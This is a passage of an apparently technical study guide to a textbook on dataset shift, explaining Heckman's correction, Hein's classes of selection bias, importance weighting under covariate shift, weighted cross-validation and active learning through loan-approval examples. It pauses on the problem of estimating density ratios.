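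$$y=\beta^\top x+\varepsilon, \qquad s=1 \ \text{ if } \ \alpha^\top z+\nu>0.$$

Here $z$ contains the recorded facts that bear on approval, $\nu$ stands for the unrecorded reasons for approving someone, and $\varepsilon$ stands for everything unrecorded that affects profit. If the officer's private impressions are informative, the two error terms are correlated. Heckman's correction assumes that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution. With the variance of $\nu$ set to one, the average profit on approved loans is

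$$E[y|x,z,s=1]=\beta^\top x+\sigma_{\varepsilon\nu}\,\lambda(z), \qquad \lambda(z)=\frac{\phi(\alpha^\top z)}{\Phi(\alpha^\top z)},$$

where $\sigma_{\varepsilon\nu}$ is the covariance of the errors, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. An ordinary regression on approved loans omits the last term, which is larger for applicants who look worse on paper. If the bank approves 16% of applicants with some profile, $\lambda$ is about 1.53. If it approves 84%, $\lambda$ is about 0.29. With a covariance of 0.5, the first group's average profit is inflated by 0.76 and the second group's by only 0.14. The few weak applicants who got loans had something else in their favour, so a weak application looks less risky than it is.

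The correction has three steps:

1. Fit a probit model, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a linear score with Gaussian noise, to the approval decisions on all applicants. This gives an estimate of $\alpha$.
2. Compute $\lambda$ for each approved applicant.
3. Regress profit on $x$ and $\lambda$ together, using the approved loans. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates the covariance. If it is zero, the selection has not biased the regression, and the case is one of simple covariate shift.

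Storkey remarks that Heckman's original maximum likelihood solution did not need the rejected examples. A student should not assume the same of the two-step version, which fits a probit model of approval and so needs data on people who were turned down. Their application forms are enough, since the probit model does not use their outcomes.

Winship and Mare list many ways the correction can fail. If the variance of $\nu$ differs between applicants, the estimates don't approach the right values however much data there is. The correction is also sensitive to the Gaussian assumption. In the simplest related problem, estimating the mean of a variable when part of its range is missing, assuming normality can cause substantial bias even when the true distribution is close to normal. With 75% of the cases observed, the bias was minimal. With 50% observed, it was substantial if the researcher knew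 nothing about the missing cases, and with less than half observed, it was substantial almost everywhere. Normality is hard to justify for loans, because most borrowers repay in full while a few cause large losses.

Another weakness is that $z$ should contain at least one variable that affects approval but not profit. The strictness of the officer who happened to handle the application might work. Without such a variable, $\lambda$ is a curved function of the same inputs already in the regression. The effect of selection can then be separated from the effect of $x$ only by the exact shape of that curve, which there is rarely any reason to trust.

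The best evidence on how the method performs comes from job training programmes, where Robert LaLonde compared statistical corrections with the results of randomised experiments. The Heckman-type estimates were closer to the experimental results than those from ordinary regression, but they often still differed substantially, and they changed depending on which variables were in the selection equation. Because the samples were small and the standard errors large, Winship and Mare don't consider this evidence conclusive. They call the method "no panacea" and advise researchers to state their assumptions and report results from several methods.

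### Hein's four kinds of selection

Hein studies classification, where $y$ is either $+1$ (repays) or $-1$ (defaults). His question is less demanding than Heckman's, because the bank may only need to know whether repayment is more likely than default, not the exact probability of repayment. Hein works directly with $p(s=1|x,y)$ instead of assuming Gaussian errors and linear equations.

| Selection | Condition | Effect on the training data | Example |
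|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $p(s=1\mid x,y)$ is constant | None | The bank approves by lottery |
| Input-dependent | $p(s=1\mid x,y)=p(s=1\mid x)$ | $p(x)$ changes, $p(y\mid x)$ does not | The bank approves by a rule applied to the form |
| Class-dependent | $p(s=1\mid x,y)=p(s=1\mid y)$ | $p(y)$ changes, $p(x\mid y)$ does not | An analyst discards most repaid loans to balance the data |
| General | None of the above | Both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ can change | The officer relies on an unrecorded interview |

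The second row is covariate shift and the third is prior probability shift. Hein shows that one can correct for class-dependent selection by moving the decision threshold, without retraining the model. If positives enter the sample with probability $a$ and negatives with probability $b$, the model should predict "positive" only when its output exceeds $a/(a+b)$ instead of one half.

Selection can only remove examples, so it cannot explain every difference between training and test data. To check whether selection could have produced the training data, Hein requires their support to lie within that of the test data, and calls this the support condition. Gretton's chapter requires the reverse, to check whether the training data cover the cases one wants to predict.

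Hein also needs a stronger selection condition, that the ratio $p_{tr}(x,y)/p_{te}(x,y)$ has an upper limit. If some kind of case is ten times as common in the training data as in the population, selection kept at most a tenth of the population, even if it kept every case of that kind. If the ratio has no upper limit, selection can't have kept any positive share of the population. This rules out even simple examples, such as training inputs that follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and test inputs that follow a Gaussian with mean 0, both with variance 1. The ratio is then $e^{x-1/2}$, which grows without limit as $x$ increases, so no selection process could turn the test distribution into the training distribution.

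### When the best classifier survives the bias

Under general selection, Bayes' rule relates the odds in the training data to the true odds:

$$\frac{p_{tr}(+|x)}{p_{tr}(-|x)}=\frac{p(s=1|+,x)}{p(s=1|-,x)}\times\frac{p_{te}(+|x)}{p_{te}(-|x)}.$$

This is the correction that Storkey's spam filter needed, except that the first ratio on the right may now differ from one input to another. Hein rewrites it on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. He defines $\eta(x)=2p(+|x)-1$, which is positive when the positive class is more likely. He then measures the bias in the labels at $x$ with a selection index. If selection keeps a positive example at $x$ with probability $a(x)$ and a negative one with probability $b(x)$, the index is

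$$s(x)=\frac{a(x)-b(x)}{a(x)+b(x)}.$$

(The index $s(x)$ and the selection variable $s$ share a letter in the chapter but are different things.) His theorem 3.3 assumes that every kind of case has some chance of selection, and gives

$$\eta_{te}(x)=\frac{\eta_{tr}(x)-s(x)}{1-s(x)\,\eta_{tr}(x)}.$$

Suppose that, among applicants with a particular form, the bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. The index is $(0.8-0.2)/(0.8+0.2)=0.6$. Suppose also that 70% of the approved applicants with this form repaid, so $\eta_{tr}=0.4$. Then

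$$\eta_{te}=\frac{0.4-0.6}{1-0.6\times0.4}\approx-0.26,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.37. The records suggest that such applicants usually repay, but in fact most of them would default.

The Bayes classifier is the one that always predicts the more likely label, so no classifier makes fewer errors on average. Hein proves that the training and test distributions have the same Bayes classifier at $x$ if and only if

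$$|\eta_{tr}(x)|\ \geq\ \mathrm{sign}(\eta_{tr}(x))\,s(x).$$

For a prediction to be right, the bias in favour of the label that looks more likely must be no greater than that label's lead in the training data. With an index of 0.6, predictions are wrong for training probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8 and right everywhere else. Where the bias favours the other label, it does no harm, because the true lead of the label that looks more likely is even larger.

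This requirement is much weaker than covariate shift, which requires the index to be zero everywhere. Here the index must be zero only where the two labels are equally likely, and it can grow as the labels become more certain. The bank can be quite biased about obviously good applicants without getting a worse classifier. The classifier's probabilities would still be wrong, which matters if the bank uses them to set interest rates.

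Hein also bounds the harm that a mild bias can do. If the index never exceeds $\delta$ in size, using the Bayes classifier of the training data raises the error rate by at most $\delta$ times the share of test cases with $|\eta_{tr}|<\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.6 and 10% of applicants fall in that range, the extra error is at most 6 percentage points. But labelled training data contain no information about $\delta$. To learn about it, the bank would have to know how its officers choose, or find out what happens to some of the people they would reject, perhaps by approving a few of them at random.

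### What the rejected applicants' forms reveal

The bank also has the forms of the people it rejected. Hein asks what the bank can learn from these forms without assuming anything about how the officers choose.

The argument is a worst-case calculation. Suppose the bank approves 80% of applicants with some profile, and 90% of those repay. If every rejected applicant would have defaulted, the true repayment rate would be $0.8\times0.9=72\%$. If every one would have repaid, it would be 92%. Either way, most applicants with this profile would repay, and the bank can trust its prediction. In general, the label is safe if

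$$|\eta_{tr}(x)|\ \geq\ \frac{1-p(s=1|x)}{p(s=1|x)}.$$

The earlier example shows how easily the bound becomes useless. An officer who approves 80% of future repayers and 20% of future defaulters, when 37% would repay, approves about 42% of applicants overall. The worst-case calculation puts the true repayment rate between 29% and 87%, which doesn't determine whether to predict repayment or default. Since $|\eta_{tr}|$ cannot exceed 1, the bound can only help where the bank approves more than half of the applicants. The chapter twice prints this condition with the inequality reversed, as $p(s=1|x)<\frac12$, so a student who uses it as printed will apply the bound where it cannot help. The equivalent condition on the densities, printed beside it, is correct.

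Hein distinguishes the bank from a medical study that keeps no records of the patients who declined to take part. The researchers may know what the general population of patients looks like, but they may not know what share of the people they approached agreed. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s=1|x)=\frac{p_{tr}(x)}{p_{te}(x)}\,p(s=1).$$

Comparing the two input distributions shows only which kinds of patients were relatively likely to take part. The bound requires the actual share of each kind that took part, and the researchers can't tell whether that was 90% or 9% without the overall share $p(s=1)$, which is the divisor missing from Storkey's equation.

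These bounds also raise a problem for importance weighting. The weight $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$ is largest where selection was least likely, which is also where the bounds constrain the true labels least. So if selection depends on the outcome, weighting gives the most influence to the least reliable labels. Hein notes this apparent contradiction and leaves it for future work. He recommends weighting for simple classifiers under covariate shift, but not for general selection bias.

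### An algorithm that discards doubtful labels

Going beyond the bounds requires an assumption. Hein assumes that two inputs probably have the same label if a path connects them through a region where test inputs are dense. Researchers in semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data from one distribution, already used a similar cluster assumption. Hein instead looks for clusters only in the test data, since selection may have created misleading ones in the training data.

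His algorithm builds a graph with one point for every training and test input, and links nearby points with a weight $w_{ij}$ that falls with distance. It then chooses a value $f_i$ for every point by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_i\,(f_i-y_i)^2+\mu\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\varphi_i\,\varphi_j\,(f_i-f_j)^2.$$

The first sum, over the $n$ labelled examples, favours predictions that match the labels. The second, a regulariser, penalises differences between the predictions at neighbouring points, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two sums. The factor $\varphi_i$ equals 1 for a test point and the estimated importance weight for a training point. With these weights and enough data, the penalty approaches a multiple of $\int\|\nabla f\|^2\,p_{te}(x)^2\,dx$, so a change in the prediction is penalised heavily in the middle of a cluster of test inputs and lightly in the gaps. Hein also removes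 the links between training points, so label information can spread only through the test data.

He compares three choices for $\gamma_i$, which controls how much each label counts. The first counts all labels equally, and the second uses the importance weight. For the third, he estimates $\eta_{tr}$ with an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled data. If the estimate is at least $c$ times the safe threshold from the bound, the algorithm keeps the importance weight. Otherwise it sets $\gamma_i$ to zero, which discards the label. He picks the largest $c$ that keeps at least half the labels in each class. This is a compromise, because the guarantee from the bound no longer applies when $c$ is below 1.

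Hein tested the algorithm on artificial data. The test population consisted of two equally common classes, which were round Gaussian clouds in the plane centred at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Each trial used 1,000 points in all, and he ran 20 trials for every setting. He tested six versions of the algorithm, combining each choice of $\gamma_i$ with either the adapted penalty above or the ordinary penalty from semi-supervised learning. He set the parameters by cross-validation on the training data. The unlabelled points were either a fresh sample from the test population or the points that selection had rejected.

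| Selection | Unlabelled points | Error with all labels kept (four versions) | Error with doubtful labels discarded, ordinary penalty | Error with doubtful labels discarded, adapted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fresh sample | 4.4–4.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Random | Rejected points | 4.8–4.9% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Input-dependent | Fresh sample | 5.3–5.4% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Input-dependent | Rejected points | 6.7–6.9% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
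| General | Fresh sample | 7.3–7.6% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| General | Rejected points | 9.0–9.6% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

Under random selection, discarding up to half the labels barely hurt performance, probably because the classes form such clear clusters. Under covariate shift, where few training points lay near the boundary between the classes, importance weighting made no noticeable difference. Discarding labels helped only under general selection.

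Discarding the doubtful labels helped mainly by improving the choice of parameters. Hein also recorded the lowest error that each version could reach with ideal parameters, and under general selection all six were between 4.8% and 5.8%. Every version could therefore have found a good classifier, but cross-validation led to the wrong parameters because it scored them against biased labels. Anyone who checks a model on held-out training data faces the same problem, whatever algorithm they use.

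The results are weaker evidence of how often the method would work in practice. The artificial data satisfy the cluster assumption almost perfectly. Hein also added the most label noise around the origin, and his selection probability is lowest along a line through the origin. The false labels were therefore concentrated where his rule was most likely to treat labels as suspect. The 6.4% figure for discarding with the ordinary penalty and a fresh sample is also uncertain, with a spread of 3.8 points between trials. Hein reports no experiment on real loans or surveys.

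### One name for different problems

Of his four cases, Hein calls all but random selection, which produces no bias, sample selection bias. His definition includes covariate shift as a special case. Storkey reserves the term for selection that depends on $y$, and writes that without this dependence "there is no bias". The editors did not reconcile the two definitions. If a bank approves applicants by a fixed rule applied to the form, its sample is biased by Hein's definition in chapter 3 but not by Storkey's in chapter 1.

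A student who follows the references will find another usage of the term. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, lists the same four cases as Hein but uses the term only for selection that depends on $x$, the case Storkey excludes. Storkey's chapter makes this harder to notice by wrongly describing her as focusing on selection that depends only on $y$.

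She made this choice because someone who only wants accurate predictions can add a variable to $x$ just because it affects selection, whereas an economist who wants to know how $x$ influences $y$ can't. In her medical example, the model should include whatever the doctors looked at when they decided whom to treat, even if it has no direct effect on the outcome. The bank could likewise have its officers write down a score after each interview and use that score as an input. If the score captured everything that influenced the officers beyond the form, general selection would become covariate shift. The bank would then need the same score for every new applicant, and it could not verify from its own records that nothing else had influenced the officers.

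Conclusions about sample selection bias can reverse depending on how it is defined. Zadrozny shows that sample selection bias does not affect logistic regression once there is enough data. In her example, $x$ lies between $-10$ and $10$ and the log-odds of the positive class are $3+2x$. She keeps points with a probability that rises with $x$, and the fitted curve barely changes. She also trained on census data in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to be included as older people, and the gap between biased and unbiased samples shrank as the training set grew.

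Under Storkey's definition the same statement is false. If the sample in the illustration had kept 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, the log-odds would rise by $\log 4\approx1.39$ at every $x$. The point where the two classes are equally likely would move from $-1.5$ to about $-2.2$, and more data sampled this way would make the estimate more precise without correcting the shift. Before relying on any result about sample selection bias, a student should find the author's assumption about $p(s=1|x,y)$ and check whether it depends on $y$.

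## Covariate shift and the case for weighting the training examples

When only the distribution of inputs differs between the training and test data, Storkey recommends fitting a model as usual. In chapter 6, Kanamori and Shimodaira disagree because they expect any practical model to be at least slightly wrong. A model that cannot express the true relation has to fit some inputs better than others, and an ordinary fit favours the inputs that are common in the training data.

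A training set has four points, at $x=0,1,2,3$, with $y=x^2$. The straight line with the smallest average squared error is $y=3x-1$, which misses every point by 1. If the test inputs are 2 and 3, equally often, this line has a mean squared test error of 1, but the line $y=5x-6$ passes through $(2,4)$ and $(3,9)$ and has a test error of 0. The relation between $x$ and $y$ is the same in training and test. The ordinary fit does worse because it gives half its weight to the points at 0 and 1, which do not occur in the test.

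More data of the same kind would not help, because a million training examples spread evenly over the four inputs would give $y=3x-1$ again. A parabola would fit all four points without weights, but the argument for weighting applies when the right curve is unknown or impractical to fit.

### Why weighting removes the bias

Under covariate shift, $p(y|x)$ is the same in both distributions, so the expected test loss is

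$$E_{te}[l]=\iint l\,p(y|x)\,p_{te}(x)\,dy\,dx=\iint \frac{p_{te}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)}\,l\,p(y|x)\,p_{tr}(x)\,dy\,dx=E_{tr}[w(x)\,l].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $p_{tr}(x)$, so it requires $p_{tr}(x)>0$ wherever $p_{te}(x)>0$. When this condition holds, the weighted average loss on training examples is a fair estimate of the test loss, even though it uses no test outputs.

In the example, each training input has probability ¼, and the test probabilities are 0, 0, ½ and ½, so the weights are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The weighted training error of $y=3x-1$ is $(0+0+2+2)/4=1$, which equals its test error. Minimising the weighted error instead of the ordinary one gives $y=5x-6$. If the test inputs also included $x=4$, this line would predict 14 there instead of the true value, 16, but its weighted error would still be 0 because there is no training example at 4 to weight.

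Shimodaira made the general argument in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He showed that if the model is misspecified, the density ratio $w(x)$ is the best choice of weights once there is enough data. He also pointed out that survey statisticians already did something equivalent by weighting each respondent in inverse proportion to their chance of being sampled.

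Chapter 6 has a more realistic example, in which Kanamori and Shimodaira fit a straight line to 100 training examples generated from $y=-x+x^3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The training inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. When they weight the training examples, the line nearly coincides with an ordinary line fitted to 100 examples from the test distribution. The curve is almost straight over the range of the test inputs, so a line can fit well there if training examples outside that range get little weight.

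In this case, the ordinary line slopes the wrong way for the test inputs. With unlimited training data, its slope would be $+0.5$, while the best line for those inputs has a slope of $-0.73$.

### Why weighting raises the variance

Weighting has a cost, because it reduces the amount of data that influences the fit. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

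In the example, the effective sample size is 4 with equal weights. With weights 0, 0, 2 and 2, it is $16/8=2$, because the fit uses only two of the four points.

This did no harm above because the outputs had no noise. Suppose each training output also contains random noise with variance 4. The weighted line joins two noisy points, so its prediction at each test input has the full noise variance of 4. The ordinary line averages over four points, and its predictions at the two test inputs have an average variance of 2. Adding the squared bias gives an expected error of $1+2=3$ for the ordinary line and $0+4=4$ for the weighted one, so the ordinary line is now the better choice despite its bias. (These figures leave out the noise in the test outputs, which no model can predict.)

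With four examples at each input instead of one, the variances fall to a quarter, while the bias stays the same. The expected error is then $1+0.5=1.5$ for the ordinary line and 1 for the weighted line. This is why Shimodaira's result in favour of full weighting applies to large samples.

If the model class contains the true relation, there is no bias for weighting to remove. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of slides for a graduate course, gives a short proof for models fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. At every $x$, the true parameters have the lowest expected loss, so they also have the lowest average loss over any distribution of inputs. The same parameters are therefore best for both the training and test distributions, and weighting can only add variance.

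Shimodaira had shown that the unweighted fit is best in this case, but only in comparison with other weighted fits and only in the limit of large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both restrictions for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters. They proved that with $n$ training examples, where $n$ is large enough, no method of any kind can improve on the ordinary fit by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Its expected loss beyond the unavoidable minimum is of the order of

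$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(I_{te}\,I_{tr}^{-1})}{n}.$$

The Fisher information matrix $I_{tr}$ measures how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters, and $I_{te}$ measures how much errors in the parameters matter at the test inputs. In a linear regression whose training inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, moving the test inputs by a distance $a$ without changing their spread raises the trace from $d$ to $d+a^2$. So covariate shift makes prediction harder even for a correct model, and weighting does not help.

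Ge and colleagues' results for misspecified models also support Shimodaira, but less generally. They show that in some cases the ordinary fit approaches the wrong answer while the weighted fit approaches the right one. They also construct a case in which no method beats the weighted fit by more than a constant factor. Unlike their guarantee for the ordinary fit, their guarantee for weighting requires an upper limit on $w(x)$. Without a limit, a few rare examples with very large weights can determine the fit.

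### Flattened weights

Shimodaira's compromise is to raise each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary fit and $\lambda=1$ gives full weighting. Values in between make the weights more even, so more of the examples influence the fit, but some of the bias remains.

A weight of 0 stays 0 for any positive $\lambda$, so the example needs a small change. Suppose 5% of test inputs are 0, 5% are 1, 45% are 2 and 45% are 3. The weights are now 0.2, 0.2, 1.8 and 1.8. The noise variance is still 4, and there is one training example at each input.

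| $\lambda$ | Line fitted to noiseless outputs | Effective sample size | Error without noise | Added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3x-1$ | 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| ½ | $3.25x-1.5$ | 3.2 | 0.84 | 2.09 | 2.93 |
| 1 | $3.66x-2.51$ | 2.4 | 0.74 | 2.52 | 3.26 |

Going halfway removes more than half of the avoidable error and adds less than a fifth of the extra variance. The total error falls only slightly here, and the best $\lambda$ depends on the noise, the sample size and the size of the misfit. Practitioners rarely know these, so they need a way to choose $\lambda$ from the data.

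Kanamori and Shimodaira use an information criterion, a score that estimates test loss from the data that produced the fit. If $\hat\theta_\lambda$ is the fit with weights $w^\lambda$, the score is

$$IC=-2\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\log p(y_i|x_i,\hat\theta_\lambda)+2\,\mathrm{tr}(KH^{-1}),$$

$$K=E_{tr}\big[w^{\lambda}\,w\,\nabla l\,\nabla l^{\top}\big],\qquad H=E_{tr}\big[w^{\lambda}\,\nabla^2 l\big].$$

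Here $\nabla l$ and $\nabla^2 l$ are the slope and curvature of the loss as the parameters change. The first term of the score uses the full weights whatever $\lambda$ is, because the aim is always to predict the test loss. The second term corrects the first, which is too optimistic because the fit has adapted to noise in the training examples. If all the weights are 1 and the model is correct, $K=H$ and the correction is twice the number of parameters, which gives the Akaike information criterion.

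As $\lambda$ rises, the first term falls and the correction grows. For the cubic curve, the sum is smallest at $\lambda=0.56$. This example uses one data set and has no test error for the resulting line, so it shows how the calculation works but not whether it helps.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

The information criterion requires a smooth loss and a well-behaved parametric model. Cross-validation doesn't, but under covariate shift the ordinary version scores models on inputs distributed like the training data rather than the test data. In the first version of the example, $y=5x-6$ misses the training points at 0 and 1 by 6 and 2. Its average squared error on the four training points is 10, against 1 for $y=3x-1$, so an ordinary score ranks $y=3x-1$ higher even though it does worse on the test inputs.

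Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, weight the held-out losses. In the version that leaves out one example at a time, the score is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j)\,l\big(x_j,y_j,\hat f_{-j}(x_j)\big),$$

where $\hat f_{-j}$ is the model trained on all the examples except the $j$th. That example had no influence on $\hat f_{-j}$, so the weighting identity applies to it directly. On average, the score therefore equals the expected test loss of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. The proof makes no assumption about the loss or the type of model, and it covers classifiers scored by their error rate. It does assume that the weights are known, whereas in practice people usually have to estimate them from unlabelled test inputs.

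Chapter 7 describes importance-weighted cross-validation, but its equations 7.37 and 7.38 leave out the weight $w$, so a student who programs them as printed will get ordinary cross-validation. The 2007 paper has the correct formulas.

The case for weighting is strongest in model selection, because even someone who fits models without weights has to choose between them, and will choose badly if the models are scored on inputs that don't match the test inputs. Sugiyama and colleagues measured this effect by fitting a line to a wave-shaped curve. The training inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. In each of 1,000 trials with 150 training examples, they chose $\lambda$ from eleven values by ten-fold cross-validation. They also tested a two-dimensional classification problem with 500 training examples.

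| Method of choosing $\lambda$ | Squared test error, regression | Test error rate, classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 13.2% |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 10.8% |
| Best $\lambda$ in hindsight | 0.069 | 9.0% |

Weighted scoring removed nearly all of the avoidable error in the regression problem and a little over half of it in the classification problem. By design, most test inputs in both problems lay where training examples were scarce, so the gains in ordinary applications are likely to be smaller.

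Weighting gave smaller gains on real data from brain-computer interfaces. Five people imagined or prepared movements while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a linear classifier was trained to distinguish two kinds of intention. Brain signals drift between sessions, so the classifier was trained on one session and tested on the second half of another. Unlabelled recordings from the first half of the test session were used to calculate the weights. Over 14 data sets, the classifier with $\lambda$ chosen by weighted cross-validation made fewer errors than the unweighted classifier five times, more errors once, and the same number eight times. The largest improvement reduced the error rate from 22.5% to 17.5%.

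Three of the five improvements came from the same person. No test set had more than 126 trials, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only a couple of trials. In six of the data sets, no positive $\lambda$ would have beaten the unweighted classifier. Weighted cross-validation did better than ordinary cross-validation three times and never did worse. These results are modest evidence that weighting can help and that choosing $\lambda$ by weighted cross-validation carries little risk.

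### Judging a model by the training inputs at hand

In chapter 7, Sugiyama, Rubens and Müller ask for an estimate of test error that is accurate for the particular training inputs a user has. The information criterion is accurate on average over all possible training sets. If each training input in the example is drawn at random from 0, 1, 2 and 3, one sample might be 0, 1, 2, 3 and another 2, 2, 3, 3. In the second sample, an ordinary fit already gives $y=5x-6$. An estimate of test error could be too high for one sample and too low for the other and still be right on average.

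The user knows the training inputs but not the noise in the outputs, so the chapter holds the inputs fixed and averages only over the noise. For models that are linear in their parameters, it uses this approach to derive a score called the importance-weighted subspace information criterion.

1. Let $\hat\alpha$ be the fitted parameters and $\alpha^*$ the best parameters for the test distribution. Apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate, the test error is $\hat\alpha^\top U\hat\alpha-2\hat\alpha^\top U\alpha^*$. For a straight line, the matrix $U$ contains the averages of 1, $x$ and $x^2$ over the test inputs. In the original example the expression is $-47.5$ for $y=3x-1$ and $-48.5$ for $y=5x-6$, which correctly differ by 1.
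2. Since $\alpha^*$ is unknown, replace it with $\tilde\alpha$, the parameters from a fully weighted fit.
3. Both fits use the same noisy outputs, which makes their product too large on average. Correct for this by adding $2\hat\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(UL\tilde L^\top)$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance and $L$ and $\tilde L$ are the matrices that turn the outputs into $\hat\alpha$ and $\tilde\alpha$.

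With the training inputs fixed, the bias of this score is of the order of $\delta/\sqrt n$, where $\delta$ is the size of the model's misfit. The bias vanishes if the model is correct. Chapter 6's criterion and weighted cross-validation have biases of the order of $1/\sqrt n$ however small the misfit is. The authors argue that the score's accuracy matters most for nearly correct models, because a rough score is enough to reject a terrible model.

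They compared the three scores on the same wave-shaped curve with noisier outputs. They repeated the experiment 30,000 times and estimated the weights from 1,000 unlabelled test inputs. The table gives the squared test error, multiplied by 100.

| Training examples | Chapter 7's criterion | Chapter 6's criterion | Weighted cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.01 | 13.50 | 12.22 |
| 100 | 8.57 | 9.01 | 8.63 |
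| 200 | 7.34 | 7.54 | 7.37 |

With 50 examples, the new criterion gave an error 11% lower than chapter 6's criterion did, but less than 2% lower than weighted cross-validation did. With 100 or more examples, the difference from weighted cross-validation was not statistically significant. Since cross-validation works with any model and any loss, it would be the more useful method to teach first.

### When the learner chooses the inputs

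In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to get outputs for, as when a chemist chooses which compounds to test. The chosen inputs usually have a different distribution from those the model will later be used on, but the distribution of the output given the input stays the same. Active learning therefore creates covariate shift by design. It suits weighting unusually well because $p_{tr}(x)$ is already known, and only $p_{te}(x)$ may need to be estimated.

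The classical theory of experimental design assumes that the model is correct. If the relation is a straight line and $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, a standard criterion puts half the measurements at each end, which determines the slope most precisely. But if $y=x^2$, every measurement will be 1 and the fitted line will be flat at 1, while the best line for evenly spread test inputs is flat at ⅓. Weighting the examples cannot correct this error, because the design has no examples between the ends.

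Kanamori and Shimodaira derive a better input distribution for use with a weighted fit. For linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, it is proportional to

$$p_{te}(x)\sqrt{x^\top H^{-1}x\left(1+\frac{(g(x)-g^*(x))^2}{\sigma^2}\right)},$$

where $g$ is the true curve, $g^*$ is the best fit in the model class, and $H$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the test inputs. The learner should sample more often where predictions are sensitive to the parameters and where the model fits badly. Finding the badly fitted regions takes some preliminary data.

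The main experiment fits a quadratic to a curve with an extra cubic term of adjustable size. The active learner takes 30 examples from the test distribution, uses them to choose a Gaussian distribution for 70 more, and then makes a weighted fit. This was compared with an ordinary fit to 100 examples from the test distribution in 1,000 trials. The ordinary method did better when the quadratic was almost correct. Active learning did better once the misfit exceeded about 0.005 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The information criterion gave values of $\lambda$ near 0 for small misfits and near 1 for large ones, as it should. Flattening the weights made much less difference than choosing the inputs did.

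In a second experiment, the active learner had 100 labelled examples with ten input variables and picked 50 more from a pool of 1,000 unlabelled inputs. It again did better than random picking when the model was misspecified. The chapter also describes a case where weighting the examples can only hurt. If the model's curve is already known and only the noise variance is unknown, every example is equally informative, so unequal weights waste data.

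Chapter 7 uses a simpler rule called ALICE, which picks inputs to minimise the variance of the weighted fit and ignores the bias. Apart from a constant factor, the variance depends only on the inputs, so the learner can compute it before seeing any outputs. Ignoring the bias is safe for a nearly correct model because, with weighting, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to $\delta^2/n$. Sugiyama, Rubens and Müller compared ALICE with the classical method, which also minimises variance but uses an unweighted fit. They again fitted a quadratic to a curve with an added cubic term of size $\delta$, using 100 examples and 1,000 trials. The table gives the test error in excess of the noise, multiplied by 1,000.

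| Method | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.005$ | $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical design, unweighted fit | 1.31 | 2.53 | 124 |
| ALICE, weighted fit | 2.08 | 2.10 | 4.61 |
| Chapter 6's two-stage design, weighted fit | 3.09 | 3.13 | 5.95 |
| Inputs drawn from the test distribution | 3.11 | 3.14 | 6.01 |

Even the best quadratic has an error of 2.5 in the last column. The classical method is clearly best when the model is correct, but its error nearly doubles at $\delta=0.005$, where the true curve looks identical to a quadratic on a graph, and the method fails completely at $\delta=0.05$. This is the strongest experimental result for weighting in either chapter, because a misfit too small to notice was enough to reverse the ranking. However, the shift was extreme. The learner could choose inputs spread up to two and a half times as widely as the test inputs, which magnified any misfit.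 Chapter 6's design barely improved on ordinary sampling here, partly because it uses some of its examples for the preliminary stage.

The learner needs outputs to choose $\lambda$, but the best inputs to measure depend on which $\lambda$ it will use. If it alternates between choosing inputs and choosing $\lambda$, it tends to choose small values of $\lambda$ early on and larger ones as data accumulate, so the early inputs suit a fit it no longer uses. The chapter's solution is to choose inputs that do well on average over all the candidate values. With 100 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this gave an error of 5.12, compared with 5.92 for ordinary sampling, 5.57 for alternating, and 5.65 for fixing a random $\lambda$ at the start. With 250 examples, fixing a random $\lambda$ did worse than ordinary sampling, at 3.91 against 3.78.

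## Estimating the weights from unlabelled test data

In the examples so far, we knew both input distributions, so we could calculate the weights. A developer usually has only a sample of inputs from training and another from use, and must estimate $w(x)=p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$ from them. The obvious approach is to estimate each density and divide.

### Why dividing two estimated densities works badly

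A kernel density estimate puts a small bump over every observed input and averages the bumps. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* show that for smooth densities in $d$ dimensions its squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, and that no other estimator has a better rate. Halving this error therefore takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension but 2,048 times as much in forty, and a spam filter may use thousands of words as inputs. According to another set of notes, *The curse of dimensionality*, going from one dimension to eight requires over six hundred times as many examples for the same accuracy.

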